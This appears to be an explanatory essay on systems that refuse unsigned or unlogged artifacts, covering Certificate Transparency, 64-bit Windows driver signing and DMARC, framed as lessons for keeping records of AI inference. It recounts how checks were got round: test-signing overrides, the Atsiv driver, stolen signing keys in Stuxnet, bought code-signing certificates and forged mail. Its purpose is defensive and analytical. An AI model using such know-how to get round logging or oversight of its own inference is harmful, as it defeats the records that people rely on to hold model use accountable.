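# Refusing unsigned or unlogged software and mail: Windows drivers, Apple notarization, Kubernetes and DMARC, and what they imply for AI inference

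## What a relying party does, and the example of Certificate Transparency

Computers constantly take in programs, device drivers, web pages and mail made by strangers. Some systems refuse these unless they arrive with proof of where they came from or that somebody has reviewed them. Four such systems have long public histories. The 64-bit versions of Windows refuse unsigned kernel drivers, the programs through which the core of the operating system controls the hardware. Macs check apps from outside Apple's store for notarization, Apple's approval after an automated scan. Companies that use Kubernetes, software for running programs across many servers, can set a cluster of servers to admit only signed container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Large mail providers reject email that fails authentication, partly under a standard called DMARC.

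All four systems have the same roles. The relying party is the Windows machine, Mac, Kubernetes cluster or receiving mail server. It checks the proof and accepts or refuses the artifact, which is the software or mail presented to it. The issuer grants the proof, which is a signature, certificate or ticket.

AI companies face a related problem with inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs. An insider might run a powerful model without leaving a record. Whether machines could refuse unrecorded inference depends on conditions that the older systems have met, or failed to meet, over twenty years.

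### Hashes, signatures, chains and revocation

An ordinary secure web connection contains all the parts. When a browser opens google.com, the server sends a certificate, a short file that ties the name google.com to a public key. Google keeps the matching private key. A certificate authority (CA) has signed the file. CAs are organisations that browser makers trust to verify who controls a website.

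To sign the file, the CA computes its hash, a fixed-length fingerprint. The common SHA-256 method produces a 32-byte hash that changes completely if one character of the file changes. The CA then combines the hash with its own private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the CA's public key can check that the signature matches the file, and forging a matching signature without the private key is infeasible.

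The browser still needs a reason to trust the CA's public key. That key comes in a second certificate, signed by a more senior CA, and this chain of certificates ends at a root certificate on a list that the browser or operating system already holds. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, models the browser's work as four checks: a trusted root has vouched for the intermediate CA, the root's key confirms the intermediate's certificate, the intermediate's key confirms the website's certificate, and the certificate is within its validity dates.

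All four checks pass when a CA signs something it should not have signed. *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues) recounts how a widely trusted CA improperly issued a certificate for Google domains in 2011, which attackers used to intercept the traffic of Iranian internet users. The CA was DigiNotar, a Dutch company that intruders had broken into. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, reports that hundreds of rogue certificates were made with DigiNotar's signing key. The remedy was revocation, the withdrawal of a certificate after its issue, and most browsers went on to reject all DigiNotar certificates. But somebody had to notice the fraud first, and domain owners had no practical way to watch every CA, because browsers trust hundreds of root CAs and most CAs can issue a certificate for any website.

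### Certificate Transparency

Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency (CT) to make such certificates visible. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specified transparency logs, which are public, append-only records where outsiders can detect any later deletion or alteration.

Usually, the CA submits a precertificate before it issues the real certificate. The precertificate has the same contents plus a deliberate defect that stops browsers from accepting it. The log returns a signed receipt, called a Signed Certificate Timestamp, in which the log operator promises to add the certificate within a fixed period, typically up to 24 hours. The CA embeds the receipt in the final certificate, and the browser verifies the log's signature on it without contacting the log. Domain owners, or monitoring services they hire, check the logs for certificates that the owners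 did not request.

The protection against tampering comes from a Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes. Take a log of seven certificates, d0 to d6. The log hashes each certificate, then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes the result, and repeats this until one root hash stands for the whole list:

- leaf hash = SHA-256(0x00 || certificate entry)
- parent hash = SHA-256(0x01 || left hash || right hash)

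The sign || joins two strings, and the different prefixes prevent anyone from passing off a parent as a leaf. The operator signs the root and publishes it. To prove that d0 is in the log, the operator supplies the hash for d1, the hash covering d2 and d3, and the hash covering d4 to d6. Anyone can combine these with the hash of d0 and check whether the result matches the published root. The proof grows by about one hash each time the log doubles, so a log of a billion entries needs a proof of only about thirty hashes. A similar proof shows that an earlier state of the log is the beginning of the present one, and an operator who has removed an entry cannot produce that proof.

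Treitz found no major browser that checks the proof of inclusion, for reasons of speed and privacy, since a browser that queries a log about a certificate reveals which site its user is visiting. Browsers rely on the receipt alone, even though a dishonest log operator could issue one and never add the certificate. Treitz shows that plain CT can identify who is to blame for a false certificate only if the log is honest. Chrome removes this assumption with an extra procedure in which users who opt in send receipts to a Google monitor, which looks for the certificates in the logs. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* also makes a conspiracy harder by requiring a certificate with embedded receipts to have two of them, or three if it is valid for more than 180 days, from at least two log operators.

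### Why the certificate authorities complied

CAs had little reason to log certificates voluntarily, and some customers had reason to object, because a certificate can name an internal server or an unannounced product, and a public log shows that name to everyone. Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018), in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, set up decoy domains and found that strangers used the logs to pick targets for scanning within minutes of a certificate's issue. Laurie and colleagues had expected that CAs would need to be compelled. In the abstract of their 2013 specification, they wrote that they intended browsers to eventually refuse unlogged certificates, "effectively forcing CAs to add all issued certificates to the logs."

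Later events support them fairly well. At first the logs held few certificates, mainly those of Google and the CA Go Daddy. Chrome then introduced a mild penalty for "extended validation" certificates, which made a company's legal name appear beside the web address. From January 2015, it stopped showing the name if the certificate was unlogged. Google had announced the plan in September 2013, but Stark and colleagues found that most CAs did not begin embedding receipts until the month before the deadline.

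In October 2016 Google announced that a year later Chrome would trust new certificates only if they complied with its CT policy. Logging remained low, and Google postponed the deadline by six months, to April 2018, in a post titled *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*. Scheitle and colleagues show that as the new deadline approached, the five largest CAs, which accounted for 99% of certificates in April 2018, logged far more, with the sharpest jumps from March onward. Let's Encrypt, a free CA, started logging precertificates in March at more than two million a day.

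O'Brien (2018), in *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome*, told every CA that Chrome would show a full-page warning on any site with a public certificate that was issued after 30 April 2018 and did not comply with its Certificate Transparency policy. Enforcement began on 24 July with Chrome 68, according to a US government notice, *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*. By the week ending 2 September, 99.5% of the connections subject to the rule complied with it.

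Customers buy certificates from a CA so that browsers will accept their websites, and a certificate that triggers a warning is close to worthless to them. That is probably most of the explanation. It also helped that a small number of CAs could do the work for millions of websites, whose owners mostly had to do nothing. Some logging was voluntary. Cloudflare, a company that delivers other people's websites, logged all the certificates it served, although no browser required this for most of them. In early 2018 it accounted for 42.4% of the compliant sites among the 10,000 most popular. Volunteers added many sites to the scheme, but they could not make an unwilling CA take part.

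When Symantec, then a large CA, improperly issued certificates, the logs supplied evidence and Chrome imposed the sanction. In 2015 Symantec admitted issuing 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, reported that Google had found several more questionable certificates using only the logs "and a few minutes of work." Chrome then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued after 1 June 2016.

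Even after 2018, the rule let CAs issue unlogged certificates. DigiCert (2026), another large CA, let customers keep certificates out of the logs if they could accept browser warnings, which are no problem for a server that no browser visits. DigiCert withdrew the option in June 2026 because Google had changed its policy. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires a CA, from 15 June 2026, to log every precertificate before it issues the matching certificate. A CA that breaks the policy risks removal from Chrome's list of trusted roots, so an unlogged certificate now endangers the CA's whole business rather than just one website's traffic.

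### Origin, examination and public record

A check can establish who made an artifact, that someone examined it, or that someone recorded it in public. A signature alone proves only that someone used a particular key, though people often treat it as proof of all three. DigiNotar's false certificates, for example, had valid signatures. If an issuer signs only after examining an artifact, the signature also proves that the examination took place, but not whether it involved weeks in a laboratory or a few minutes of automated scanning. A log receipt shows that the artifact is, or soon will be, open to inspection, not that anyone will inspect it.

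The four systems ask for different combinations.

| System | Who made it | Examination | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows kernel drivers | Yes, by the publisher's certificate | Not at first; for new drivers now, laboratory tests or an automated scan | No; Microsoft keeps its own records |
| Apple notarization | Yes, by a developer certificate from Apple | Yes, an automated scan | No; Apple keeps its own records |
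| Kubernetes with Sigstore, a set of free signing tools | Yes, by a key or identity that the cluster's operator has approved | Only if the operator's policy demands it | Normally yes, in Sigstore's log |
| DMARC | Only the sending domain | No | No; mail providers send reports to the domain's owner |

Only Sigstore resembles CT in the last column. Where the platform owner keeps the records, outsiders have no full list of what it approved, and they learn of a bad approval when someone finds the artifact in use. DMARC reports alert a domain owner to mail sent in the domain's name, but nobody else sees the reports. Private records may be good enough against strangers, but they are much less useful when the suspect works for the organisation that keeps them.

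### Six questions for any refusal

Whatever a check establishes, refusal can still leak. Six questions find most of the leaks, and CT gives a first set of answers.

1. Can the check be avoided? A check is strongest at a chokepoint, a place through which every use of the artifact must pass. Chrome alone was not one. Stark and colleagues read 75 help-forum threads about CT errors, and in 19% of them users remarked that the site worked in another browser. That gap has since narrowed, because Edge, Firefox, Safari and Brave now enforce CT too.

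2. Can the refused party switch it off? A website has no power over its visitors' browsers. The visitors do have an override, a way to let a refused artifact through, and in the week ending 2 September 2018 they used it on 49.0% of CT warnings, against 28.2% of all certificate warnings that could be bypassed. CT survived this because the CAs and their customers wanted no warnings at all. An override does far more damage where the person who wants the artifact accepted also administers the machine that checks it.

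3. What does the issuer examine? A CA verifies control of the domain. A log verifies only that the certificate chains to a known root, and it may accept one that has expired or that its CA has revoked. Laurie and colleagues warn that a receipt is no guarantee against a false certificate, since the domain's owner may not have looked at the log, or the CA may have declined to revoke.

4. Who pays for a wrong refusal? In autumn 2016 a bug in out-of-date copies of Chrome produced errors on large numbers of correctly logged sites. Users disabled their antivirus software or reset their browsers in search of a cure. One wrote, "I had to download another browser, which im starting to like." A relying party that loses users through its mistakes has a motive to refuse less. Many operators therefore begin with an audit mode, in which the check records what it would have refused but refuses nothing.

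5. What is exempt? Chrome spared certificates issued before May 2018, a legacy exemption of the kind that keeps older artifacts working under a new rule. It also spared private CAs that a company runs for its own network, and it let administrators turn enforcement off on the devices they manage. Web certificates expire, so the exemption for old ones closed by itself within a few years. Old software can stay in use much longer.

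6. Does revocation reach the check? Logs help people decide what to revoke, as *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) points out, but a log receipt remains valid after the CA has withdrawn the certificate. The browser has to learn of the withdrawal some other way. One way is OCSP, an online service that reports a certificate's current status, and DeBlasio (2026), in *Change to Chrome's CT policy*, notes that the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on rules, made OCSP optional for CAs two years earlier. News about the logs themselves has to arrive as well. Chrome receives a fresh list of recognised logs every day. If a copy of Chrome has had no update for 70 days, it fails open, meaning that it accepts what it can no longer check, and unlogged certificates work in it again.

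## 2006 to 2015: 64-bit Windows begins to refuse unsigned kernel drivers

The oldest of the four refusals began with Windows Vista, which Microsoft released to businesses in November 2006. It concerns the kernel, the part of Windows that manages memory, files and hardware. An ordinary program works inside its own share of memory and has to go through the kernel for everything else. But many drivers, including most of those for graphics cards and network adapters, run inside the kernel with all of its powers, so a mistake in one can crash the whole computer. A malicious one can read any program's memory, disable antivirus software and edit the lists Windows uses to track what is running.

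Security researchers call malware that hides itself this way a rootkit. eWeek's *Microsoft Hardens Vista Against Kernel-Mode Malware* described the new rule as a direct attempt to limit the spread of rootkits. Microsoft had other reasons too. If every driver names its publisher, Microsoft can tell whose code was running when a computer crashed. Signed drivers also supported copy protection for films and music, which some users suspected was the real purpose.

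### The check at load time

Earlier versions of Windows let the user decide whether to allow an unsigned driver, as OSNews' *Windows Vista x64 to Require Signed Drivers* noted when Microsoft announced the change. On 64-bit Vista, not even an administrator could load one in normal operation. Microsoft's *Digital Signatures for Kernel Modules on Systems Running Windows Vista* (2007) describes the procedure, from the publisher to the user's machine.

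1. The publisher buys a software publishing certificate from a commercial CA, which verifies the publisher's identity. The publisher keeps the matching private key.
2. The publisher makes a catalog, a file that lists a hash for each file in the driver package. The hash of the driver itself covers the program code but leaves out the space for a signature, so that adding a signature later does not change the hash.
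3. The publisher signs the catalog. The signature includes the publisher's certificate, a second certificate that links the CA to Microsoft, and a timestamp in which an outside service confirms the date of signing.
4. When the driver is about to load, Windows computes its hash again, using the SHA-1 method, and looks for the result in the catalog. If anyone has altered the code since the signing, the hashes differ.
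5. Windows also checks the signature on the catalog and follows the chain of certificates up to a Microsoft root.

The second certificate in step 3 is a cross-certificate. Commercial CAs have their own roots, but the Vista kernel recognises only Microsoft's. Microsoft therefore signed the root key of each CA that it had approved, which produced this chain:

driver catalog → publisher's certificate → commercial CA → Microsoft Code Verification Root

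Each item in the chain carries a signature from the next, and the cross-certificate supplies the last link. Drivers signed this way became known as cross-signed drivers, and Microsoft did not begin to withdraw trust from them until 2026.

Drivers that load while Windows is starting also need a signature inside the driver file. A typical Vista machine could hold more than a hundred catalogs, and searching them all for the right hash would have slowed every startup.

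Microsoft's example of a refusal is toaster.sys, a sample driver for an imaginary toaster. If the driver is unsigned, Windows does not load it into the kernel, the toaster fails to start, and Windows records the reason in an event log. The same happens if a damaged disk sector corrupts a signed driver.

### Why the rule began on 64-bit machines

On 32-bit Vista, signatures remained optional for most drivers. Microsoft's paper does not explain the difference, but the likely reason is that a strict rule would break less on 64-bit Windows. Few people were using it yet, and hardware makers had to write new drivers for it anyway because it cannot load 32-bit ones. On 32-bit machines, the same rule would have disabled printers and sound cards that people already owned, including some whose makers had stopped supporting them or gone out of business.

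Microsoft could therefore start with almost no legacy exemption, and it never had to set a date when 32-bit users' devices would stop working. As people replaced their computers with 64-bit ones over the following years, they came under the strict rule without anyone having to switch it on.

The requirement was harder on small developers than on large hardware firms. Under the plan OSNews reported, a publisher needed a $500-a-year certificate that VeriSign sold only to commercial entities, so someone who wrote a free driver at home had no obvious way to qualify.

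### Test signing and other overrides

Developers have to run drivers that are not ready for release, so Microsoft provided overrides. Attaching a kernel debugger, a tool for inspecting the kernel from outside, turned enforcement off. Pressing F8 during startup opened a menu with an option to turn it off until the next restart.

Test-signing mode lasted longer. An administrator turned it on with one command that changed the machine's startup settings. Windows still required a signature on each driver, but it accepted certificates from any issuer, so developers could create their own with a free tool. The mode was off by default, and some copy-protected media might not play while it was on.

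Anyone who had administrator rights and could restart the machine could therefore bypass the check. This was acceptable for Microsoft's purposes because the overrides were too awkward for ordinary products to rely on. A hardware maker, for example, could hardly ask customers to press F8 every time they started their computers. But the rule gave little protection against a determined administrator or malware that had gained administrator rights.

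In *Windows Vista Kernel Mode Security*, a review for the security company Symantec, Conover still judged that Vista's kernel protections together gave attackers far fewer ways in, though he also found weaknesses that malicious code could exploit. Driver signing was only one of the protections he reviewed, so his verdict does not show how much signing achieved alone.

### A known publisher and unexamined code

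In cross-signing, the CA examined the company and never saw the code. A publisher could instead put a driver through the tests of Windows Hardware Quality Labs (WHQL), and Microsoft would then sign it, but Microsoft had not yet devised tests for many kinds of driver. Chappell explains in *Back Doors for Cross-Signed Drivers* that cross-signing was the route for these, and that it offered some assurance that a driver came from a specific known publisher, whatever its quality.

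A driver called Atsiv exposed this gap within a year of Vista's release. It had a valid signature, and its advertised purpose was to load unsigned drivers. Once in the kernel, Atsiv loaded them in a way that bypassed the signature check, and they did not appear in the standard list of loaded drivers.

Scott Field, a security architect at Microsoft, gave the company's answer in August 2007 in *x64 Driver Signing Update* (Field, 2007). He wrote that driver signing was "not a security boundary" and could not determine whether code was good or bad. Its main benefit was to identify the author, and it had done so in this case. VeriSign revoked the certificate, and Microsoft's antivirus program began to remove the driver.

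Many readers who commented on the post were unhappy. One had just got a small display working on 64-bit Vista and complained that Microsoft had broken it again. Another pointed out that anyone could extract the driver from Atsiv, sign it with a newly bought certificate and release it again. The second objection is more serious for security, because if a new identity costs a few hundred dollars, revoking the old one only delays an attacker willing to pay again.

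The other weak point was the publisher's private key. Microsoft warned in its 2007 paper that anyone who stole one could sign malicious code that would appear to come from a legitimate company. Microsoft could advise publishers on storing their keys, but it did not control the machines that held them.

### Stuxnet

The theft that Microsoft had warned about became public in 2010 with Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. A timeline from the University of Texas at Austin dates the earliest known version, whose driver had no signature, to June 2009. By 25 January 2010 the worm had a driver with a valid signature from Realtek Semiconductor, a Taiwanese chip maker. An antivirus company in Belarus reported the worm on 17 June, and VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July.

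The next day the security company ESET found another Stuxnet driver, this one signed with JMicron Technology's key. ESET's *Win32/Stuxnet Signed Binaries* (2010) noted that both firms had offices in the Hsinchu Science Park in Taiwan, which suggests that somebody might have stolen the keys there in person. *Stuxnet and stolen certificates*, published on the antivirus company Kaspersky's site Securelist, raised another possibility, that a certificate-stealing trojan had infected both companies. Either explanation fit the facts known at the time.

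Revocation did little for machines that already had the worm. Realtek's certificate had expired before VeriSign revoked it, according to Softpedia's *New Stuxnet Related Malware Signed Using Certificate from JMicron*. JMicron's would have expired in July 2012, F-Secure reported, so revoking it at least denied the attackers two more years of signing. But the driver would still load without warning, according to Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions*. Kelm (2010), writing on a cryptography mailing list twelve days after the Realtek revocation, confirmed that the revocation made no difference on Windows XP.

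XP had no compulsory driver check, and these reports do not show a Stuxnet driver passing the one on 64-bit Vista. A stolen key would have been just as useful there, though, because revocation did not reliably affect that check either. Some drivers load before the computer has a network connection, so Windows cannot check with a CA that their certificates are still valid. The kernel had its own list of revoked keys, but Field explained that an updated list took effect only after a restart. A CA's decision to revoke a key had little effect on a driver already installed until Microsoft had added the key to that list and the machine had received it.

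Timestamps also complicated revocation. A signature with a trusted timestamp stays valid after the certificate expires, so that devices keep working. When a CA revokes a certificate, it therefore chooses an effective date, and signatures timestamped before that date stay valid. The date must be early enough to invalidate the malware, but if it is too early, legitimate software stops working too. For the Realtek certificate, the CA chose the day the attackers had signed the malware, which also invalidated legitimate Realtek programs signed after that day.

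### Measuring the abuse

Stuxnet made stolen certificates famous but didn't show how common they were. Researchers tried to measure that in three studies from 2017 and 2018. The studies cover Windows code signing in general, not only drivers, and their data cover the years up to 2017.

The first study, *Certified Malware* by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, used reports from 10.9 million computers that ran Symantec's products. After filtering out adware and files without a full chain of certificates, the researchers had 153,853 signed files. They counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it, and 189 files with proper signatures met this test. A threshold of five products gave 1,136 files, so the count of 189 is low partly because they chose a strict threshold.

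The 189 files used 111 certificates. The researchers looked at what else each certificate had signed to infer how the attackers had obtained it. At least 75 had signed both legitimate software and malware, so they probably belonged to real companies. The researchers believed that attackers had obtained the private keys for 72 of these. In the other three cases, malware had infected the developers' machines and got into programs that the developers then signed. CAs appeared to have issued another 27 certificates to impostors or shell companies, including one in the name of a Korean delivery firm.

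Kim and colleagues wrote to 23 of the publishers and received eight replies. Five of the eight had not known about the abuse, and one said all its developers had access to the machines that stored its signing keys. By the time of the study, CAs had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates. The researchers estimated that an abused certificate had an 80% chance of remaining unrevoked more than five and a half years after it was first used to sign malware.

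The second study, *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018), collected 145,582 code-signing certificates and checked the CAs' revocation lists every day from April to September 2017. Industry rules gave a CA seven days to revoke a certificate after learning that the certificate had been used to sign malware. The average delay between the first detection of the malware and revocation was 171.4 days, and the median was 38. A minority of very slow cases, the longest of which took 1,553 days, raised the average. These figures exclude certificates that were never revoked.

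To estimate how many abused certificates were in use, the researchers borrowed a method that biologists use to count wild animals. It takes two separate samples and looks at how much they overlap:

estimated total = (number in sample 1 × number in sample 2) ÷ number in both

If one source knows of 100 bad certificates, another knows of 80, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 400. Applied to data from Symantec and VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, this method gave weekly averages of 1,004 to 1,786 unrevoked certificates that had signed malware. These are lower bounds because security companies share samples, which increases the overlap and reduces the estimate.

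Even a prompt revocation could fail. CAs sometimes set the effective date so late that some malware stayed valid. The researchers counted 45 such certificates in their detailed analysis and 62 in their summary table. Windows also accepted certificates whose revocation status it could not check. The researchers found 788 certificates that contained no address for checking revocation, and one CA reseller had let the web domain for its revocation list lapse, so anyone could buy it.

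Attackers could also buy a certificate. Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Issued for Abuse*, searched 28 online forums and other black-market sites and identified four leading vendors. Ordinary certificates mostly cost between $350 and $500, and those that required stricter identity checks by the CA cost up to $3,000. One vendor opened a web shop that displayed its stock. By recording this stock every five minutes, the researchers counted 41 sales in 104 days, worth $16,150.

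The researchers also collected 14,221 properly signed malware files from 2017, which used 1,163 certificates. Of the certificates on files with trusted timestamps, about 45% had signed malware within a month of being issued. Certificates stolen from established companies would usually be older, so this supports the vendors' claim that they obtained new ones directly from CAs. The direct evidence is weaker, because the researchers could link only five of the certificates to the shop, and only by inference. Demand came mostly from malware authors who wanted to avoid the warnings that Windows shows for unfamiliar downloads, so the sales are weak evidence of how many buyers wanted to sign drivers.

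*Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a far larger collection, with files up to 2024. CAs had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates that had signed malware. It is still unclear how much of the abuse came from theft and how much from fraud, because the researchers could determine the cause for only 602 of the 23,252 abused certificates from public CAs.

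## 2012 to 2022: DMARC lets domain owners ask for rejection, and mailing lists break

Microsoft wrote both the driver-signing rule and the code that enforced it, but no single organisation controls email. Many thousands of organisations run mail servers, and each decides what to accept. SMTP, the protocol that carries mail between them, originally had no way to check who sent a message, so anyone could send one that appeared to come from a bank or a colleague.

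DMARC, short for Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance, dates from 2012. It lets the owner of a domain, such as bank.example, publish a request for other people's servers to refuse mail forged in the domain's name. It builds on two older checks, SPF and DKIM.

### SPF, DKIM and identifier alignment

An email has two sender addresses, much as a paper letter has one on the envelope and another on the letterhead. Servers use the envelope address to report a failed delivery, and the recipient rarely sees it. The recipient's mail program displays the other address, in the From line. SMTP does not require the two to match.

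Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain owner uses DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names, to list the network addresses of servers allowed to send the domain's mail. When a message arrives, the receiving server looks up the list for the envelope domain and checks whether the sending server is on it.

With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server hashes the body of the message and some of its header lines, signs the result with a private key, and adds the signature and the name of the signing domain to the message. The receiving server checks the signature with the public key from that domain's DNS entries. Whoever controls a domain's DNS entries can sign for it without a certificate authority, and nobody examines the sender or the message.

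A forger can satisfy both checks and still deceive the reader. He registers evil.example, publishes correct SPF and DKIM entries for it, and writes bank.example in the From line. SPF and DKIM both pass, because evil.example really did send the message. DMARC therefore adds identifier alignment, the requirement that the authenticated domain match the domain in the visible From line. A message passes DMARC if at least one of these is true:

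- SPF passes, and the envelope domain matches the From domain.
- A DKIM signature verifies, and the signing domain matches the From domain.

By default a subdomain counts as a match, so a signature from news.bank.example matches bank.example. A domain owner can instead choose strict alignment, which requires the two names to be identical.

### None, quarantine and reject

The domain owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail. It is one line of text in DNS:

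v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@bank.example

The p stands for policy. *BOD 18-01*, a 2017 order from the US Department of Homeland Security to federal agencies, explains its three possible values. With p=none, the domain owner gives receivers no guidance on failing messages. With p=quarantine, the owner asks receivers to put failing messages in the junk folder, where users may still find them and be harmed. With p=reject, the owner asks receivers to refuse failing messages before delivery.

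Domain owners use the rua entry to ask receivers for regular summaries of the mail they saw under the domain's name and what happened to it. A policy of p=none with reports is therefore an audit mode for the domain owner. A large organisation often finds that a payroll company or newsletter service sends mail in its name without proper authentication, and can fix this before any mail bounces. Owners can also apply a policy to a percentage of failing mail. DHS passed on a thirteen-stage schedule from Google that starts with monitoring, moves to quarantining 1% of failing messages, and ends with rejecting all of them.

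At every stage the domain owner is only making a request. The receiving server is the relying party, and it can ignore the request or never look it up. Even a server that normally follows DMARC may make exceptions under what the specification calls local policy, such as for a forwarding service that many of its users rely on. The server's administrator controls this override, and the domain owner can't prevent it.

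### One message through a mailing list

DMARC works well when mail travels straight from the sender's server to the recipient's, but much legitimate mail takes an indirect route. *Interoperability Issues between Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Martin, Lear and colleagues, 2016) examines these routes one by one. It was written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. Mailing lists were the worst affected.

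Suppose Ana has an account at mail.example, which publishes p=reject. She writes to a mailing list at lists.example, and Ben subscribes to it from inbox.example.

1. Ana's provider signs her message with its DKIM key and sends it to the list. SPF and DKIM both pass for mail.example.
2. The list software puts "[garden]" in front of the subject and adds a footer that explains how to unsubscribe. The text no longer matches the hash that Ana's provider signed.
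3. The list sends a copy to Ben. Ana's address stays in the From line, but the list puts its own address on the envelope, so that it will hear about failed deliveries.
4. Ben's server runs its checks and looks for a domain that matches mail.example.

| Check | Domain | Result | Matches the From line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | lists.example | Pass | No |
| DKIM signature from Ana's provider | mail.example | Fail | Yes |
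| DKIM signature from the list, if it adds one | lists.example | Pass | No |

No row has both a pass and a match. Ben's server looks up the policy of mail.example, finds p=reject, and refuses a message that Ana wrote and Ben had asked to receive.

The list then gets a failure notice. List software treats repeated notices as a sign that an address no longer works, so it may suspend or remove Ben. This happens because Ana's provider published a strict policy and Ben's provider followed it. A subscriber whose server ignores DMARC keeps getting the mail.

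Simple forwarding causes a milder version of the problem. A university may give its graduates an address for life that forwards everything to their current mailbox. If the university's server keeps the original envelope address, SPF fails, because the server is not on the sender's list of approved servers. If it substitutes its own address, SPF passes, but for a domain that doesn't match the From line. Either way, the message can pass DMARC only through DKIM, and only if no server has altered the content on the way. Some servers correct the format of a date, convert the text to another encoding, or strip a suspicious attachment, and each of these changes can break the signature. DKIM has an option that tolerates text added at the end, such as a mailing list's footer, but few senders use it because it would also let an attacker add text to a genuine message.

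### ADSP, an earlier attempt

The IETF had already seen this kind of damage. In 2009 it standardised ADSP (Author Domain Signing Practices), which let a domain owner announce that it signed all its mail with DKIM, or also ask receivers to discard any message without a valid signature from the domain. Hardly anyone used ADSP, and the IETF retired it in November 2013. In explaining the decision, the IETF described domains that had asked receivers to discard unsigned mail while their users were posting to mailing lists. Receivers refused the posts, and list software removed innocent subscribers.

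DMARC was more forgiving in one respect, since a message could pass on SPF alone. It also gave domain owners reports and let them tighten the policy gradually, so they could find their mistakes before asking for rejection. None of this helped Ben, because his list alters the message and sends it from a different domain, so it can't pass DMARC through either SPF or DKIM. Ana's provider can see the failures in its reports but can't fix the list.

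### Yahoo and AOL in April 2014

This mattered little in DMARC's first two years, because the domain owners who asked for rejection were mostly companies that write directly to their customers. Messages such as a bank's payment notices rarely go through mailing lists.

In early April 2014, Yahoo published p=reject for yahoo.com, the domain of its users' personal mailboxes. AOL did the same for aol.com later that month. Spammers had been forging users' addresses in messages to those users' contacts, who tended to trust a familiar name. The policy let every receiver that followed DMARC refuse these forgeries.

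It also made those receivers refuse the posts that Yahoo and AOL users sent to mailing lists. List operators got no useful notice. Their software recorded many bounces and began to suspend subscribers at other large providers, and the IETF's own lists were among those affected. Martin and colleagues say the policies also affected news sites that let readers send an article to a friend from their own address, and scanners and security cameras that send mail as their owner. Companies that send newsletters for small businesses have the same problem if the customer's only address is at a domain with a reject policy.

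Yahoo and AOL kept the policy, and everyone else had to adapt. Some of the software involved was very old. Martin and colleagues mention that the original version of ezmlm, a once popular mailing list program, was still in use although its last update was in 1997.

### Rewriting the From line

A list operator could respond by no longer altering messages, which would keep the DKIM signature valid but mean giving up the footer and the subject tag. It could send each post as an attachment to a new message, which many mail programs, especially on phones, displayed badly. It could turn away members from domains with strict policies, who would complain of unfair exclusion. At the least, it could stop counting bounces caused by failed authentication, so that Ben would miss Ana's posts but stay subscribed.

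Most rewrote the From line. Ana's post now arrives from "Ana via Garden" with the address garden@lists.example. The list signs the message with its own DKIM key, and the signing domain matches the new From line, so DMARC passes. Mailman, a widely used list program, offered this within weeks of Yahoo's change, and by 2016 several other programs did too.

After rewriting, Ben may reply to the whole list when he means to answer only Ana, and his filters and address book no longer recognise her. Martin and colleagues concede that such changes "may to some extent defeat the purpose of DMARC itself." The check now authenticates the list, and the only sign that Ana wrote the message is a display name, which anyone can type. But a list operator can make these changes without waiting for Ana's provider or Ben's, which probably explains the success of rewriting better than any technical merit.

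### Why ARC did not replace rewriting

ARC (Authenticated Received Chain), which the IETF published as an experimental protocol in 2019, was supposed to make rewriting unnecessary. The list's server checks Ana's message when it arrives, before adding the footer, then signs a record of the result and sends it on with the altered message. Ben's server finds that Ana's DKIM signature no longer verifies, but it can accept the message based on the signed record from lists.example that the signature was good when the list received it. If the message passes through several servers, each adds a signed record to the chain.

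ARC works only if Ben's server trusts lists.example. A spammer can also run a server, invent a message from Ana and attach a signed statement that it passed every check. ARC proves who made the statement but not that it is true, so each receiver must judge which intermediaries are honest. A provider with hundreds of millions of mailboxes can judge this from the mail its users receive, but a small one has little to go on, as Martin and colleagues had observed about lists of trusted forwarders in general.

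The list operator also can't tell which receivers will accept its ARC records. If even a few large ones don't, it has to keep rewriting, and once it rewrites for everybody, ARC no longer helps it. In 2017, DHS described ARC as a draft that some of the world's largest mail providers were already validating. In 2023, *You've Got Report* (Ashiq, Li and colleagues) called its deployment "extremely rare."

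People were still arguing that year about who had been at fault. On the IETF's DMARC mailing list, Murray Kucherawy, an editor of the 2015 DMARC specification that RFC 9989 has since replaced, argued that the IETF must take the strongest possible stance against deployments that knowingly break lists, because the damage falls on innocent third parties. A participant signing as Ale answered that the damage occurs only when one party publishes p=reject and another honours it. In Ale's view, rewriting had become the de facto standard and the lists had already recovered. Both are right about the facts. The lists did recover, but their operators did the work and their readers put up with the result, although neither group had caused the problem.

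### How receivers treated forged mail

Yahoo's change showed that the largest providers acted on p=reject, but not how many others did. To test this, Hu and Wang (2018), in *End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks*, opened accounts at 35 popular mail services and sent each one 1,500 forged messages, 52,500 in all, between December 2017 and January 2018. The forgeries used the names of 30 well-known domains. Ten had no SPF, DKIM or DMARC entries, ten had entries but no strict policy, and ten had a reject policy. The researchers also varied the content and sent from two kinds of network address.

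At least one forgery reached the inbox at 34 of the 35 services. Hotmail was the exception, but it also delivered a forgery, with a warning, when the researchers used a sender address from the recipient's contacts.

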